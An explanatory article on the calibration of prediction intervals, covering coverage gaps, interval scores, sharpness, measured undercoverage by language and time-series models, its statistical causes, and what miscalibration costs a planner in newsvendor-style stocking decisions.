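# Why calibration matters for acting on model forecasts: the gap between stated and actual coverage of prediction intervals

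## What does a 90% prediction interval promise, and how is the promise checked?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Statistical and machine-learning models produce these intervals for things such as electricity demand, retail sales and epidemics, and people use them to decide how much stock, money or spare capacity to keep. The intervals are calibrated if outcomes fall inside them as often as stated. If outcomes fall inside less often, people who rely on the intervals take more risk than they chose.

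In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combined forecasts from 30 modeling groups and forecast a likely range of 5,400 to 26,800 new flu admissions nationwide for the week ending 27 December. A hospital manager has to set holiday rosters and decide which planned operations to postpone before that week, and the top of the range is an obvious level to plan for. Hospitals admitted about 33,301 flu patients that week (KSL, *CDC says 2025-26 flu season 'moderately severe' as cases hit 11 million*), roughly a quarter more than the top of the range. Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu activity high but easing* (2026) later singled out the season for its severe early peak and the strain on hospital capacity.

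A single miss or hit is weak evidence about a forecaster, though. Even a perfectly calibrated 90% interval misses one time in ten, and CDC wrote only "likely", without giving a percentage. CDC had a hit in *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), which gave a range of 8,300 to 34,400 for the week ending 28 November 2026. The count was 17,955, according to Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a web page that republishes the hospital data. To judge the forecaster, one has to establish what probability the range is meant to have, then count how often outcomes fall inside such ranges over many forecasts.

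### What the forecaster claims

People often confuse a prediction interval with a confidence interval for a mean. Suppose a bakery has records of 100 days' sales, which follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 loaves. A 90% confidence interval for the average extends about 1.6 loaves on either side of the estimate, because averaging over 100 days cancels most of the daily variation. A 90% prediction interval for tomorrow's sales extends about 16.5 loaves on either side. With 10,000 days of records, the confidence interval shrinks to 0.16 loaves on either side, while the prediction interval barely changes, to 16.4. A baker who stocked only as many loaves as the top of the 100-day confidence interval would run out on about 43% of days.

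The ends of a prediction interval are usually quantiles. The 95% quantile of a forecast is the value that the outcome should stay at or below with probability 95%. An interval from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile has a nominal level, or stated probability, of 90%, and statisticians call it equal-tailed because it leaves 5% on each side. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) also discusses the shortest interval with the required probability, which can leave unequal amounts on the two sides. The difference matters to anyone who acts on only one end. A manager who staffs for the top end of an equal-tailed 90% interval accepts a 5% chance of falling short, but with another 90% interval the chance could be anything up to 10%.

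### Counting, and how far to trust the count

Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that did fall inside their intervals:

empirical coverage = (number of outcomes with lower end ≤ outcome ≤ upper end) ÷ (number of intervals)

*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes coverage as perhaps the most commonly used measure of interval forecasts. The coverage gap is the nominal level minus the empirical coverage, so 90% intervals that contain 82% of outcomes have a gap of 8 points. Some researchers ignore the sign of the gap. For example, *Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts* (2025) averages the absolute difference over forecast horizons of one to 20 years. That is a fair way to grade a method, but it hides the sign, which a planner most needs to know. A positive gap means more shortfalls than planned, and a negative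 one means money spent on more protection than planned.

Empirical coverage also varies by chance. If the true coverage is p and the n outcomes are independent, the standard error of the empirical coverage (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% this is 0.3/√n, or 3 percentage points with 100 outcomes and about 1 point with 1,000. Chance could plausibly explain an observed coverage of 85% after 100 outcomes, since it is less than two standard errors below 90%. After 1,000 outcomes the same 85% is more than five standard errors below, which is strong evidence that the true coverage is less than 90%. *conformalForecast* (2026), which introduces a software package for time-series intervals, plots coverage over the latest 100 forecasts. Such a curve would often range between 84% and 96% even if the true coverage were exactly 90%.

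Coverage is even harder to check at higher levels. A 99% interval with exactly 99% coverage has no misses in 100 independent outcomes about 37% of the time. If its actual coverage is only 98%, it misses twice as often as stated, but it still has no misses in 100 outcomes about 13% of the time.

Outcomes are rarely independent. Fifty state forecasts for the same week can all miss together when an epidemic changes direction. If 1,000 outcomes came in 20 blocks of 50, and every outcome in a block hit or missed together, the standard error would be 6.7 points instead of 1. Misses also cluster in time. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026), CDC warned that forecast performance had declined in recent weeks while admissions were rising. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, noted that such dependence often hinders formal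 tests of calibration. A reported "91% coverage over 5,000 forecasts" may therefore rest on far less evidence than 5,000 independent forecasts would provide.

### The reliability curve

A reliability curve checks the whole forecast distribution, whereas coverage at one level checks only the share of outcomes that fall between two quantiles. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, build the curve from a series of levels, such as 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. For each level, they count the share of outcomes at or below the forecast's quantile, then plot this observed share on the vertical axis against the stated share on the horizontal axis. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error.

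Suppose 12% of outcomes fall below the 5% quantile and 84% fall below the 95% quantile. The 90% interval then covers 84 − 12 = 72% of outcomes, 18 points less than stated. The curve also shows where the misses fell, with 12% below the interval and 16% above it. Intervals that are too narrow on both sides produce this shape, above the diagonal at the low levels and below it at the high ones. If a forecaster habitually guesses too high, the curve lies above the diagonal throughout, and the remedy is to shift the intervals down, because widening them would not correct the bias.

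Kuleshov and colleagues also condense the curve into one number, the sum of squared distances between stated and observed shares. In the example, with the 50% quantile exactly right, the sum is 0.07² + 0 + 0.11² = 0.017. It helps to compare models but, like the unsigned gap, doesn't show the direction of the error. Kuleshov and colleagues advise drawing the curve from data not used to fit or adjust the model, because a model's errors tend to be smaller on familiar data than on new cases.

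### Why good coverage is not enough

A forecaster judged only on the coverage gap could get a perfect score without knowing anything about flu. They could forecast 0 to 10 million admissions in nine weeks out of ten, and 0 to 1 in the tenth. Only the wide intervals would contain the actual number, so coverage would be 90% and the gap zero.

Methods built in good faith can also reach their stated coverage by widening their intervals. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) tested models that predict the result of a repeated psychology experiment from earlier studies. Some of the intervals reached or exceeded their stated coverage only by becoming considerably wider, and for one replication, ManyBabies 4, they were so wide that they were largely uninformative.

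The missing quality is sharpness, meaning how narrow the intervals are, whatever the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues argued that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated, and they showed with a simulation why both halves of the aim matter. In each of 10,000 rounds a computer drew a "state of the atmosphere" at random and then an outcome scattered around that state. Four imaginary forecasters issued intervals:

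| Forecaster | Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Knows the state and the scatter around it | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | Knows the state, but picks at random among three faulty forecasts | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | Knows the state, but blends in a displaced forecast | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | Ignores the state and uses the long-run record | 90.7% | 4.65 |

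Coverage alone would not identify the ideal forecaster. The climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's, so a planner who relied on them would have to plan for a wider range of outcomes in every round.

The climatological forecaster's 90% is its marginal coverage, which is averaged over all cases and so doesn't show when the misses occur. Its conditional coverage, which is coverage within a given kind of case, drops to about 63% when the state lies two units above its average.

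### The interval score

Since coverage and width pull against each other, statisticians combine them. The interval score, which Brehmer and Gneiting trace to work by Winkler in 1972, adds a charge for misses to the width:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance of a miss

Here α is the share of misses that the nominal level allows, 0.1 for a 90% interval, so the penalty is 2/α = 20 for each unit by which the outcome lies outside the interval. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 65, the interval [40, 60] scores its width plus the penalty, 20 + 20 × 5 = 120, while the wider interval [30, 70] contains the outcome and scores only its width, 40. If the outcome were 55, both intervals would contain it, and the narrower one would score better, with 20 against 40.

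The factor 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval, determines how wide the interval should be to minimize the expected score. Raising the upper end by one small unit always adds one unit of width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 units whenever the outcome lies above that end. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score until the chance of an outcome above the upper end falls to 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting their true 5% and 95% quantiles. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that, among the scores that reward honest equal-tailed intervals, this is essentially the only one that treats both sides alike and is unaffected when all values shift by a constant.

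The score weighs each miss by its size. If the narrow interval [40, 60] always misses by 5 units when it misses, it scores better on average than [30, 70] until it misses one time in five, which is twice the rate its level allows. If it misses by 10 units, the break-even point is one in ten. A good average score therefore doesn't guarantee a small coverage gap, so a careful evaluation reports both the score and the gap.

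When the outcome is a small count, such as daily sales of a slow-moving product, coverage above the nominal level is not necessarily a fault in the forecast. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a count that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four intervals qualify as equal-tailed 80% intervals, from [1, 2] with 80% coverage to [0, 3] with 100%, and all four have an expected score of 3.

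The score is also in the units of the outcome, so a few large misses can dominate. If we treat CDC's two flu ranges as 90% intervals, the one from November 2026 scores its width, 26,100, and the one from December 2025 scores 21,400 + 20 × 6,501 = 151,420. To compare scores across many products or regions, analysts divide by a measure of how much each series varies. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) used a scaled version to compare 25 methods of forecasting customer purchases on a marketplace. The method with the best single-number forecasts ranked eleventh on its intervals, so a team that chose it for those forecasts would have passed over ten methods with better intervals.

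### Can two interval forecasts always be ranked?

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, argue that coverage and width do not always determine which of two interval forecasts is better. They imagine a researcher who has two long series of intervals with the same nominal level but doesn't know which quantiles the forecasters used. If both series are calibrated, the researcher can prefer the narrower. But suppose one series covers 88% of outcomes, while the other covers 91% and is a fifth wider. The researcher then has to decide how much extra width the higher coverage justifies.

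Scoring intervals by a fixed trade-off between width and coverage can reward useless forecasts. Suppose the loss is λ times the width, minus 1 whenever the interval contains the outcome. A single point has no width and almost never contains the outcome, so its loss is almost always zero. For a normally distributed outcome with standard deviation σ, the correct 90% interval has an expected loss of 3.29λσ − 0.9. If λ is 0.1, the point has the lower expected loss once σ exceeds about 2.7. The rule therefore favors a point over the correct interval in volatile periods, when planners most need an interval. Choosing λ to suit σ would require knowing the distribution that the forecasters are trying to predict.

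The interval score avoids this problem, but it can favor a wider interval with too little coverage over a shorter one with correct coverage. Askanazi and colleagues show this with a lopsided distribution, with most outcomes near zero and a long upper tail, and a nominal level of 75%. The shortest interval that covers 75% of outcomes has a width of 0.13 and an expected score of 0.29, where lower is better. A second interval has a width of 0.19 and covers only 70% of outcomes, yet it scores 0.26. This happens because the score rewards closeness to the equal-tailed quantiles, while the first interval was chosen to be as short as possible. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters would do better to publish whole probability distributions, which established scores can rank.

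Brehmer and Gneiting replied with a proof that, for broad and practically relevant classes of distributions, no score rewards forecasters for reporting their true shortest interval. The question was still open for some smooth distributions, including mixtures of bell curves, when they wrote. They agree that full distributions are the gold standard, but their advice on intervals is milder. They recommend asking every forecaster for equal-tailed intervals and using the interval score.

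That advice is sound for someone who has to act, because an action usually depends on one end of the interval. In the lopsided example, a shopkeeper who stocks up to the top of the shortest interval runs out 25% of the time. With the wider interval, which has worse coverage, the shopkeeper runs out about 9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an exact equal-tailed interval. A lender who counts on income of at least the lower end does better with the shortest interval. It starts at zero, so outcomes never fall below it, whereas they fall below the wider interval about 21% of the time. The shopkeeper and the lender would therefore rightly rank the same two forecasts differently.

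## How far do models' intervals fall short of their stated level, and why?

In recent tests, the coverage gap ranges from about zero to more than 50 percentage points. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have the largest gaps, although on some tasks their intervals come close to the stated level. Models built for time series, such as hourly electricity demand, usually come within a few percentage points of the stated level when they forecast one step ahead.

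### Language models forecasting the news

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, gave 11 language models 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles. One question asked how far the world's silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025 (the answer was 117.6 million ounces). The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and the study used only models whose documented knowledge ended before then. In the main test, a model could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval.

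No model reached 90% coverage. Eight of the 11 results were:

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Misses compared with the stated 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 2.1 times |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 2.5 times |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 2.6 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 3.2 times |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 3.7 times |
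| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 3.9 times |

With 1,000 independent questions the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so chance can't explain gaps of 11 to 28 points.

Many of the misses were also large. Qin and Andriushchenko computed the interval score on logarithms, so the penalty for a miss depends on the ratio between the outcome and the nearer end of the interval. GPT-5.4's average score was 7.32. The score adds 20 points for each logarithmic unit between the outcome and the interval, and GPT-5.4 missed on about a quarter of the questions. Its misses were therefore beyond the nearer end by an average factor of up to 4.4, or about 3.8 if a typical interval's upper end was twice its lower end. A few enormous misses could account for much of that average, but it suggests that slightly widening every interval would not have lowered the score much.

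Coverage fell as the quantities grew. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of outcomes above 100,000, and several covered less than half of the latter. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the models judge large scales poorly. Grouping the questions by outcome may also contribute to the fall. Some outcomes are large because they exceeded all reasonable expectations, so even a calibrated forecaster would miss more often among the largest. But most questions indicate the rough size of the answer, so this effect probably explains only part of such a steep decline.

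Coverage was also lower when the prompt asked for an interval without naming a level, falling from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who asks a chatbot for a "likely range" may therefore get a narrower range than someone who asks for 90%, and has no stated level to check it against.

### Does it help to ask for a higher level?

A cautious user might respond to these results by asking for a 99% interval. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested 99% intervals from small, inexpensive OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models. Their benchmark, FermiEval, consists of rough-estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The answers already exist, so the intervals aren't forecasts, but their coverage is measured the same way. The models gave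 both ends of each interval as whole powers of ten.

On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Coverage also hardly changed with the level requested. On the 500 test questions, GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a stated level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The standard error is about 2 points, so these results are consistent with little or no change. A user who requested 99% intervals instead of 90% ones to cut the risk of a miss from one in ten to one in a hundred would still have faced a risk of more than one in three.

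The larger models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at 80%, 90% and 95% widened their intervals when asked for more coverage, but not by enough, and the gap between stated and actual coverage grew with the stated level.

Epstein and colleagues then applied a conformal correction, which widened every interval by an amount learned from the models' errors on other questions. Coverage rose to about 99%. The average interval score at the 99% level fell from 293 to 119, a reduction of 59.4% across the three models. (Their abstract gives 54%, which matches the reduction for GPT-4o-mini alone.)

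The correction made the stated level accurate, but it couldn't add knowledge the model lacked, and the intervals were still far from sharp. GPT-4o-mini's score was still 109, in units of powers of ten. If 1% of the answers still fell outside the intervals, by ten powers of ten on average, those misses would contribute 20 points. The other 89 points would be width, and an interval from 1 to 10⁸⁹ is useless for planning. The intervals could be narrow only if the misses were much larger than that.

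### The same models on different tasks

Newer models' intervals can still fall far short of their stated level. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models data from invented worlds and asked them to estimate causal effects, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. A computer generated each world from known equations, so the estimates could be graded against the true effect. The models wrote and ran their own analysis programs and reported 95% intervals. These are confidence intervals for a fixed effect rather than prediction intervals, but they should also contain the true value 95% of the time.

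Across 2,231 intervals, coverage was 39%. It was 56% on an exam designed to resemble real research problems and 37% on a harder one. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models tested, had 46% coverage. Coverage depended heavily on data quality, falling from 79% when the models could observe the variables directly to 29% when they had to reconstruct important variables from very noisy measurements. Leban and colleagues note that coverage was also far below the stated level in benchmarks by Hobor and colleagues (2026) and Renda and colleagues (*OpenEstimate*, 2025).

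Models' intervals come much closer to their stated level in forecasts of economic experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the published plans of studies whose results appeared in 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The models had no internet access, and the prompt told them to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling variation in the study. For five of the six models, 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported effects. For the sixth, GPT-5.1, they contained only 65.3%. Wider intervals also tended to go with larger errors, so readers could use the width to judge which results were harder to predict.

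The small number of papers limits how reassuring this is. The sample for GPT-6 Astra had only 21, and if the intervals for each paper's results all hit or all missed together, the standard error would be almost 9 points. A sample this small could easily hide a true gap of several points, but not one as large as those in the causal exams.

Three models show how much depends on the task:

| Model | Test with the larger gap | Economic experiments, stated level 80% |
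|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | News questions: 74.6% at a stated 90% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | News questions: 73.6% at a stated 90% | Between 74.7% and 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Causal effects: 46% at a stated 95% | Between 74.7% and 82.9% |

GPT-5.1's coverage was about 15 percentage points below the stated level in both tests. Claude Opus 4.6's intervals missed 2.6 times as often as stated on the news questions, but at most 1.3 times as often on the experiments. GPT-6 Astra's miss rate varied even more, from almost 11 times the stated rate on the causal exams to at most 1.3 times on the experiments. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the same model's intervals on another.

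The forecasts of the experiments may have done so well because the prompt named the sources of uncertainty and the study plans were detailed. It may also have helped that the effects fall in a narrow range. In Vivalt's sample, predicting no effect every time would have given a typical error of only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations of the outcome. The answers to the news questions, by contrast, ranged from fractions to quantities above 100,000.

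### Models built for time series

In *RareCP*, Heurich, Granz and Landgraf (2026) measured the intervals of eight general-purpose time-series models at a stated level of 80%. These models learn from many different series and can then forecast a new one without further training. The 22 datasets included electricity use, road traffic, births and river flow, and every forecast was for the next step only, such as the next hour or week.

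| Model | Average coverage | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 83% | 76% | 91% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 82% | 61% | 95% |
| TiRex | 80% | 72% | 87% |
| Moirai-2 | 78% | 55% | 90% |
| Chronos-2 | 76% | 52% | 92% |
| TabPFN-TS | 76% | 63% | 89% |
| Toto | 75% | 64% | 90% |
| Lag-Llama | 64% | 24% | 85% |

Seven of the eight averages are within 5 points of the target. One likely reason is that many of these models output quantiles directly, after training on very large numbers of past outcomes. A language model writes its interval as text, and most of its training does not involve quantiles.

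Coverage also varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Chronos-2's intervals covered 76% of outcomes on average, but 92% on one set of hourly solar-power data and 52% on a collection of hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition. A solar operator who used them would have held more reserve than intended, while someone with data like the M4 series would have seen outcomes fall outside the intervals more than twice as often as planned.

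### Estimated values treated as known

The simplest cause of a coverage gap is a formula that treats estimates as exact. Suppose a baker has ten days of sales records, and sales follow a bell curve. If the true average and standard deviation are known, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average. If the baker uses the ten-day average and standard deviation instead, the interval covers only about 90.5% of future days.

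Part of the lost coverage comes from the estimated average, which varies from one set of ten days to another and so adds a tenth to the variance of the forecast error. If the baker knew the true standard deviation, this alone would reduce coverage to 93.8%. The rest comes from estimating the standard deviation. When the ten days are unusually similar, the estimate is too small and the interval is too narrow. Other sets of days make the estimate too large, but the extra coverage they give doesn't fully compensate.

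The exact remedy uses Student's t distribution, which is wider than the bell curve because it allows for error in the estimated standard deviation. With ten observations, the interval should extend 2.26 × √(1 + 1/10) = 2.37 estimated standard deviations on either side. This is 21% wider than the baker's interval and restores coverage to 95%.

The error matters more at higher stated levels. With the same ten days of data, a 99% interval from the simple formula covers 96.4%, so it misses 3.6 times as often as stated, compared with 1.9 times for the 95% interval. The error shrinks with more data, and with 100 days the simple 95% interval covers 94.6%. Flexible models can produce intervals that are too narrow even with a lot of data, because they fit some of the noise in their training examples.

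This cause is mathematically proven, but it can't explain the worst results above. Even with only two observations, the simple 95% interval would cover 64% of outcomes, compared with 39% in the causal exams. The models in those exams also had much more data. One problem included 1,600 rows with the exact values of variables that were otherwise measured only with noise.

### A wrong model

More data doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Suppose the bakery's sales have a standard deviation of 10 loaves on nine days out of ten, and of 50 loaves on the tenth, when there may be a market in town. Average sales are the same on both kinds of day, and the baker can't tell them apart in advance. A bell curve fitted to years of records would have a standard deviation of 18.4 loaves. Its 90% interval would cover 94% of days, but its 99% interval would cover only 96.6%, missing more than three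 times as often as stated. Someone who checked only the 90% interval would think the forecasts were cautious, and would take too much risk if they then relied on the 99% interval.

Bayesian methods account for the uncertainty in an estimated average and standard deviation, but they don't correct for assuming the wrong shape of distribution. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a range of possible values for the average and standard deviation, weights them by how well they fit the records, and averages the resulting forecasts. With ten days of bell-shaped sales and a standard neutral starting point, this gives exactly the wider t interval. In the market-town example, though, the forecaster averages only over bell curves. As records accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the curve with a standard deviation of 18.4 loaves, and the 99% interval again covers 96.6%. Kuleshov and colleagues, who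 devised the reliability curve described earlier, say Bayesian intervals often miss their stated level because of wrong models and approximate computation.

The causal exams include a clear case of a wrong statistical model. In one problem, a treatment affected the outcome through an intermediate variable for which the models had only noisy measurements. Such noise makes the link between two variables look weaker than it is. The true effect was −0.121, but Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. All eight models whose work Leban and colleagues examined in detail missed the true effect on every attempt. Without a correction for the noise, more data would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

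In another problem, the treated and untreated groups hardly overlapped, so the answer depended on the formula used to extrapolate between them. Two simple formulas gave effects of 0.34 to 0.41, close to the true 0.42. A more flexible curve gave 0.11, and another approach gave 0.20 or 0.82, depending on the details. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three attempts. A standard interval measures how much the estimate would vary with new data under one formula. It leaves out the differences between formulas, which were much larger here.

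It is less certain how many of the other misses have the same explanation. The models computed their intervals with standard methods in 95% of the failed analyses that Leban and colleagues examined, but the successful analyses used the same methods in similar proportions. So the choice of method alone can't distinguish good intervals from bad ones.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

Uncertainty usually grows with the forecast horizon, and an interval that doesn't grow with it will lose coverage. Take a price that changes each week by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Over h weeks the changes add up, and the standard deviation of the total is √h, so a correct 90% interval for week 4 is twice as wide as for week 1. If a forecaster uses the one-week width throughout, coverage falls as follows:

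| Weeks ahead | Coverage of a 90% interval that keeps its one-week width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 12 | 36% |

Intervals that widen with the forecast horizon can still widen too slowly. Suppose a forecaster estimates a trend from 20 yearly changes and extends it for ten years. If the variance of one year's random change is 1, ten years of random changes contribute a variance of 10. Error in the estimated trend adds another 10²/20 = 5, because the error in the yearly rate accumulates over the ten years. A 90% interval calculated from the random changes alone, as if the trend were known exactly, covers only 82% of outcomes.

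Some series behave differently. River flow, for example, tends to return to its seasonal average, so beyond some horizon its intervals should stop widening. The arithmetic proves that a fixed width can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often forecasting models make that mistake. The tests by Heurich and colleagues can't show this either, because they cover only the next step. A retailer who has to order stock twelve weeks ahead therefore has little reason to rely on a model's 80% coverage in those tests.

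### Intervals in the wrong place

Some intervals fall short of their stated coverage because they are centered in the wrong place, even though they are wide enough. People often call this overconfidence too, which wrongly suggests that the intervals are too narrow. Suppose a 90% interval for a normally distributed outcome has the correct width, but its center is one standard deviation too low. It then covers the outcome 74% of the time, and nearly all the misses are above its upper end. A manager who staffs to the upper end of the interval runs short 26% of the time instead of 5%. Widening the interval to restore 90% coverage would make it 39% wider and still leave nearly all the misses above it.

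On the hourly M4 time series, TiRex and Chronos-2 had intervals of the same average width, 0.31 standard deviations of the data, but TiRex covered 79% of outcomes and Chronos-2 only 52%. Lag-Llama's intervals were more than three times as wide, at 1.06, yet covered just 24%. Differences in average width can't explain these results, so either the centers were wrong, or the models made their intervals wide in the wrong hours or for the wrong series. Qin and Andriushchenko found a milder version of this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose intervals were comparatively wide but still missed about a third of the outcomes.

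Leban and colleagues examined 1,358 intervals that missed the true effect. They classed 72% as too narrow but well centered, and 27% as built around a wrong estimate. The typical narrow interval would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to reach the true value, and the typical misplaced one 7.1 times as wide. The share of misplaced intervals rose from zero with clean data to 39% with the noisiest measurements.

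Their definition of "well centered" is generous, though. It allows an error of up to 0.25 after dividing by one plus the size of the effect. In the example above, the true effect is −0.121 and the estimate is −0.017, so the scaled error is 0.104 ÷ 1.121 = 0.09. The estimate counts as well centered even though it is only about a seventh of the true effect. Under a stricter definition, more of the misses would count as misplaced, so 27% is best read as a minimum.

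Multiplying the width of every interval by one factor, estimated from past errors, can correct intervals that are reliably centered but too narrow. If the centers are wrong in different directions on different problems, that factor has to be large enough for the worst problem, which makes all the other intervals needlessly wide.

### Do language models use only part of their own distribution?

None of these causes explains why small language models gave almost the same coverage whether asked for 90% or 99%. Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that the model has an internal probability distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it for each request. The slice contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position varies at random between requests. The model then reports the correct quantiles of the slice, as if the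 slice were the whole distribution.

If the full distribution is calibrated, an interval with stated level p will cover a share p × β of outcomes. With β = 0.65, coverage would be 58.5% at a stated 90%, 61.8% at 95% and 64.4% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage at those levels was 63%, 59% and 64%. The hypothesis explains why coverage levels off at around 65%, but it also predicts a slow rise that the data don't clearly show.

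A second experiment gives it some indirect support. Instead of asking GPT-4o-mini for an interval, Epstein and colleagues read the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer as it began to write, and built intervals from the most probable answers. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. The model's probabilities were therefore spread over more answers than its stated intervals included. But some of that spread was in the wrong places, since the interval score at the 90% level worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 despite the higher coverage. Coverage at the 99% level was also still 9 points short.

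Rounding could also account for some of the flat coverage. The models had to give whole powers of ten, so a slightly wider interval might round to the same endpoints. A request for 99% would then often produce the same interval as a request for 90%, whichever part of its distribution the model had used.

The perception tunnel hypothesis would be easy to test. Suppose that β is 0.65 and that someone asks a model for a 90% interval many times. The lower ends should then be spread evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% points of the full distribution. Their 5th percentile would be at the 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5% point, which is where the lower end of a correct 90% interval belongs. The same reasoning works for the upper end and for any value of β. Combining many answers in this way should therefore restore the stated coverage, provided that the full distribution is calibrated. Epstein and colleagues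 prove that the method recovers the correct quantiles if their assumption holds, but they report no experiment with it, so the perception tunnel remains a conjecture.

If a model used a different slice each time, its answers to identical questions should vary. Vivalt ran every economic forecasting request twice. The five models with good coverage gave nearly the same forecasts both times, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. GPT-5.1, the only model with a clear coverage gap, had the lowest correlation, at 0.90, and its forecasts changed at least twice as much on average as any other model's. This fits the hypothesis, but GPT-5.1 was also the oldest and least accurate of the six, and a weaker model could easily be both less consistent and less well calibrated even if the hypothesis is false.

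## What does the gap cost someone who acts at a fixed confidence level?

Many organizations act on forecasts using a fixed-level rule, which means they choose a confidence level in advance and plan for the interval at that level. A shop might stock enough to meet the 95% quantile of forecast demand, or a hospital might staff for the top of a 90% interval. Under such a rule, any error in the interval becomes an error in the action. If the forecast's 95% quantile is really the 84% quantile, the shop runs out 16% of the time instead of 5%, even though it followed the rule correctly.

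Ordering less means running out more often, which costs money, but it also leaves less unsold stock. Economists weigh this loss against the savings in the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

### The best single order

Let cu be the cost of each unit of unmet demand, usually the lost profit, and co the cost of each unsold unit. Suppose a shop plans to order Q units and is considering one more. If F(Q) is the probability that demand is at most Q, the extra unit sells with probability 1 − F(Q) and saves cu. Otherwise it stays on the shelf and costs co. It is worth ordering as long as cu × (1 − F(Q)) is greater than co × F(Q). The advantage shrinks as the order grows, and it disappears when

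F(Q) = cu ÷ (cu + co)

The best order is therefore the cu/(cu + co) quantile of demand. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) explains that when demand comes in whole units, the best order is the smallest Q for which F(Q) reaches that ratio.

In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and clears any leftovers in January for $40. Each ornament it is short costs it $25 and each one left over costs it $15, so it should order the smallest number that has at least a 25 ÷ (25 + 15) = 62.5% chance of meeting demand. Demand is at most six with probability 45% and at most seven with probability 75%, so the shop should order seven. Seven would still be the best order if the 75% were actually as low as 63%.

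The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by a chosen quantile. A shop that stocks to the 95% quantile acts as if a shortage cost 19 times as much as a surplus, because 19 ÷ (19 + 1) = 95%.

### Too narrow and too wide

Suppose that demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that cu is 19 and co is 1. The forecast has the right mean, but its standard deviation may be wrong. The shop orders the forecast's 95% quantile, which is 100 plus 1.645 times the forecast's standard deviation. The expected cost of ordering Q is

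co × (Q − 100) + (cu + co) × expected shortage

Here the expected shortage is 20 × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], with z = (Q − 100) ÷ 20. The symbols φ and Φ stand for the height of the standard bell curve at z and the area to the left of z. Three forecasts give these results, rounded to one decimal:

| Standard deviation in the forecast | Coverage of its 90% interval | Order | Chance of meeting all demand | Shortage cost | Surplus cost | Total |
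|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (too narrow) | 67.6% | 119.7 | 83.8% | 32.5 | 21.4 | 53.9 |
| 20 (correct) | 90.0% | 132.9 | 95.0% | 7.9 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| 28 (too wide) | 97.9% | 146.1 | 98.9% | 1.4 | 46.1 | 47.5 |

Even the correct forecast has an expected cost of 41.3, because demand is uncertain. Only a sharper forecast could reduce this minimum. The extra cost of a wrong forecast, called regret, is 12.6 for the narrow forecast (31% of the minimum) and 6.3 for the wide one (15%).

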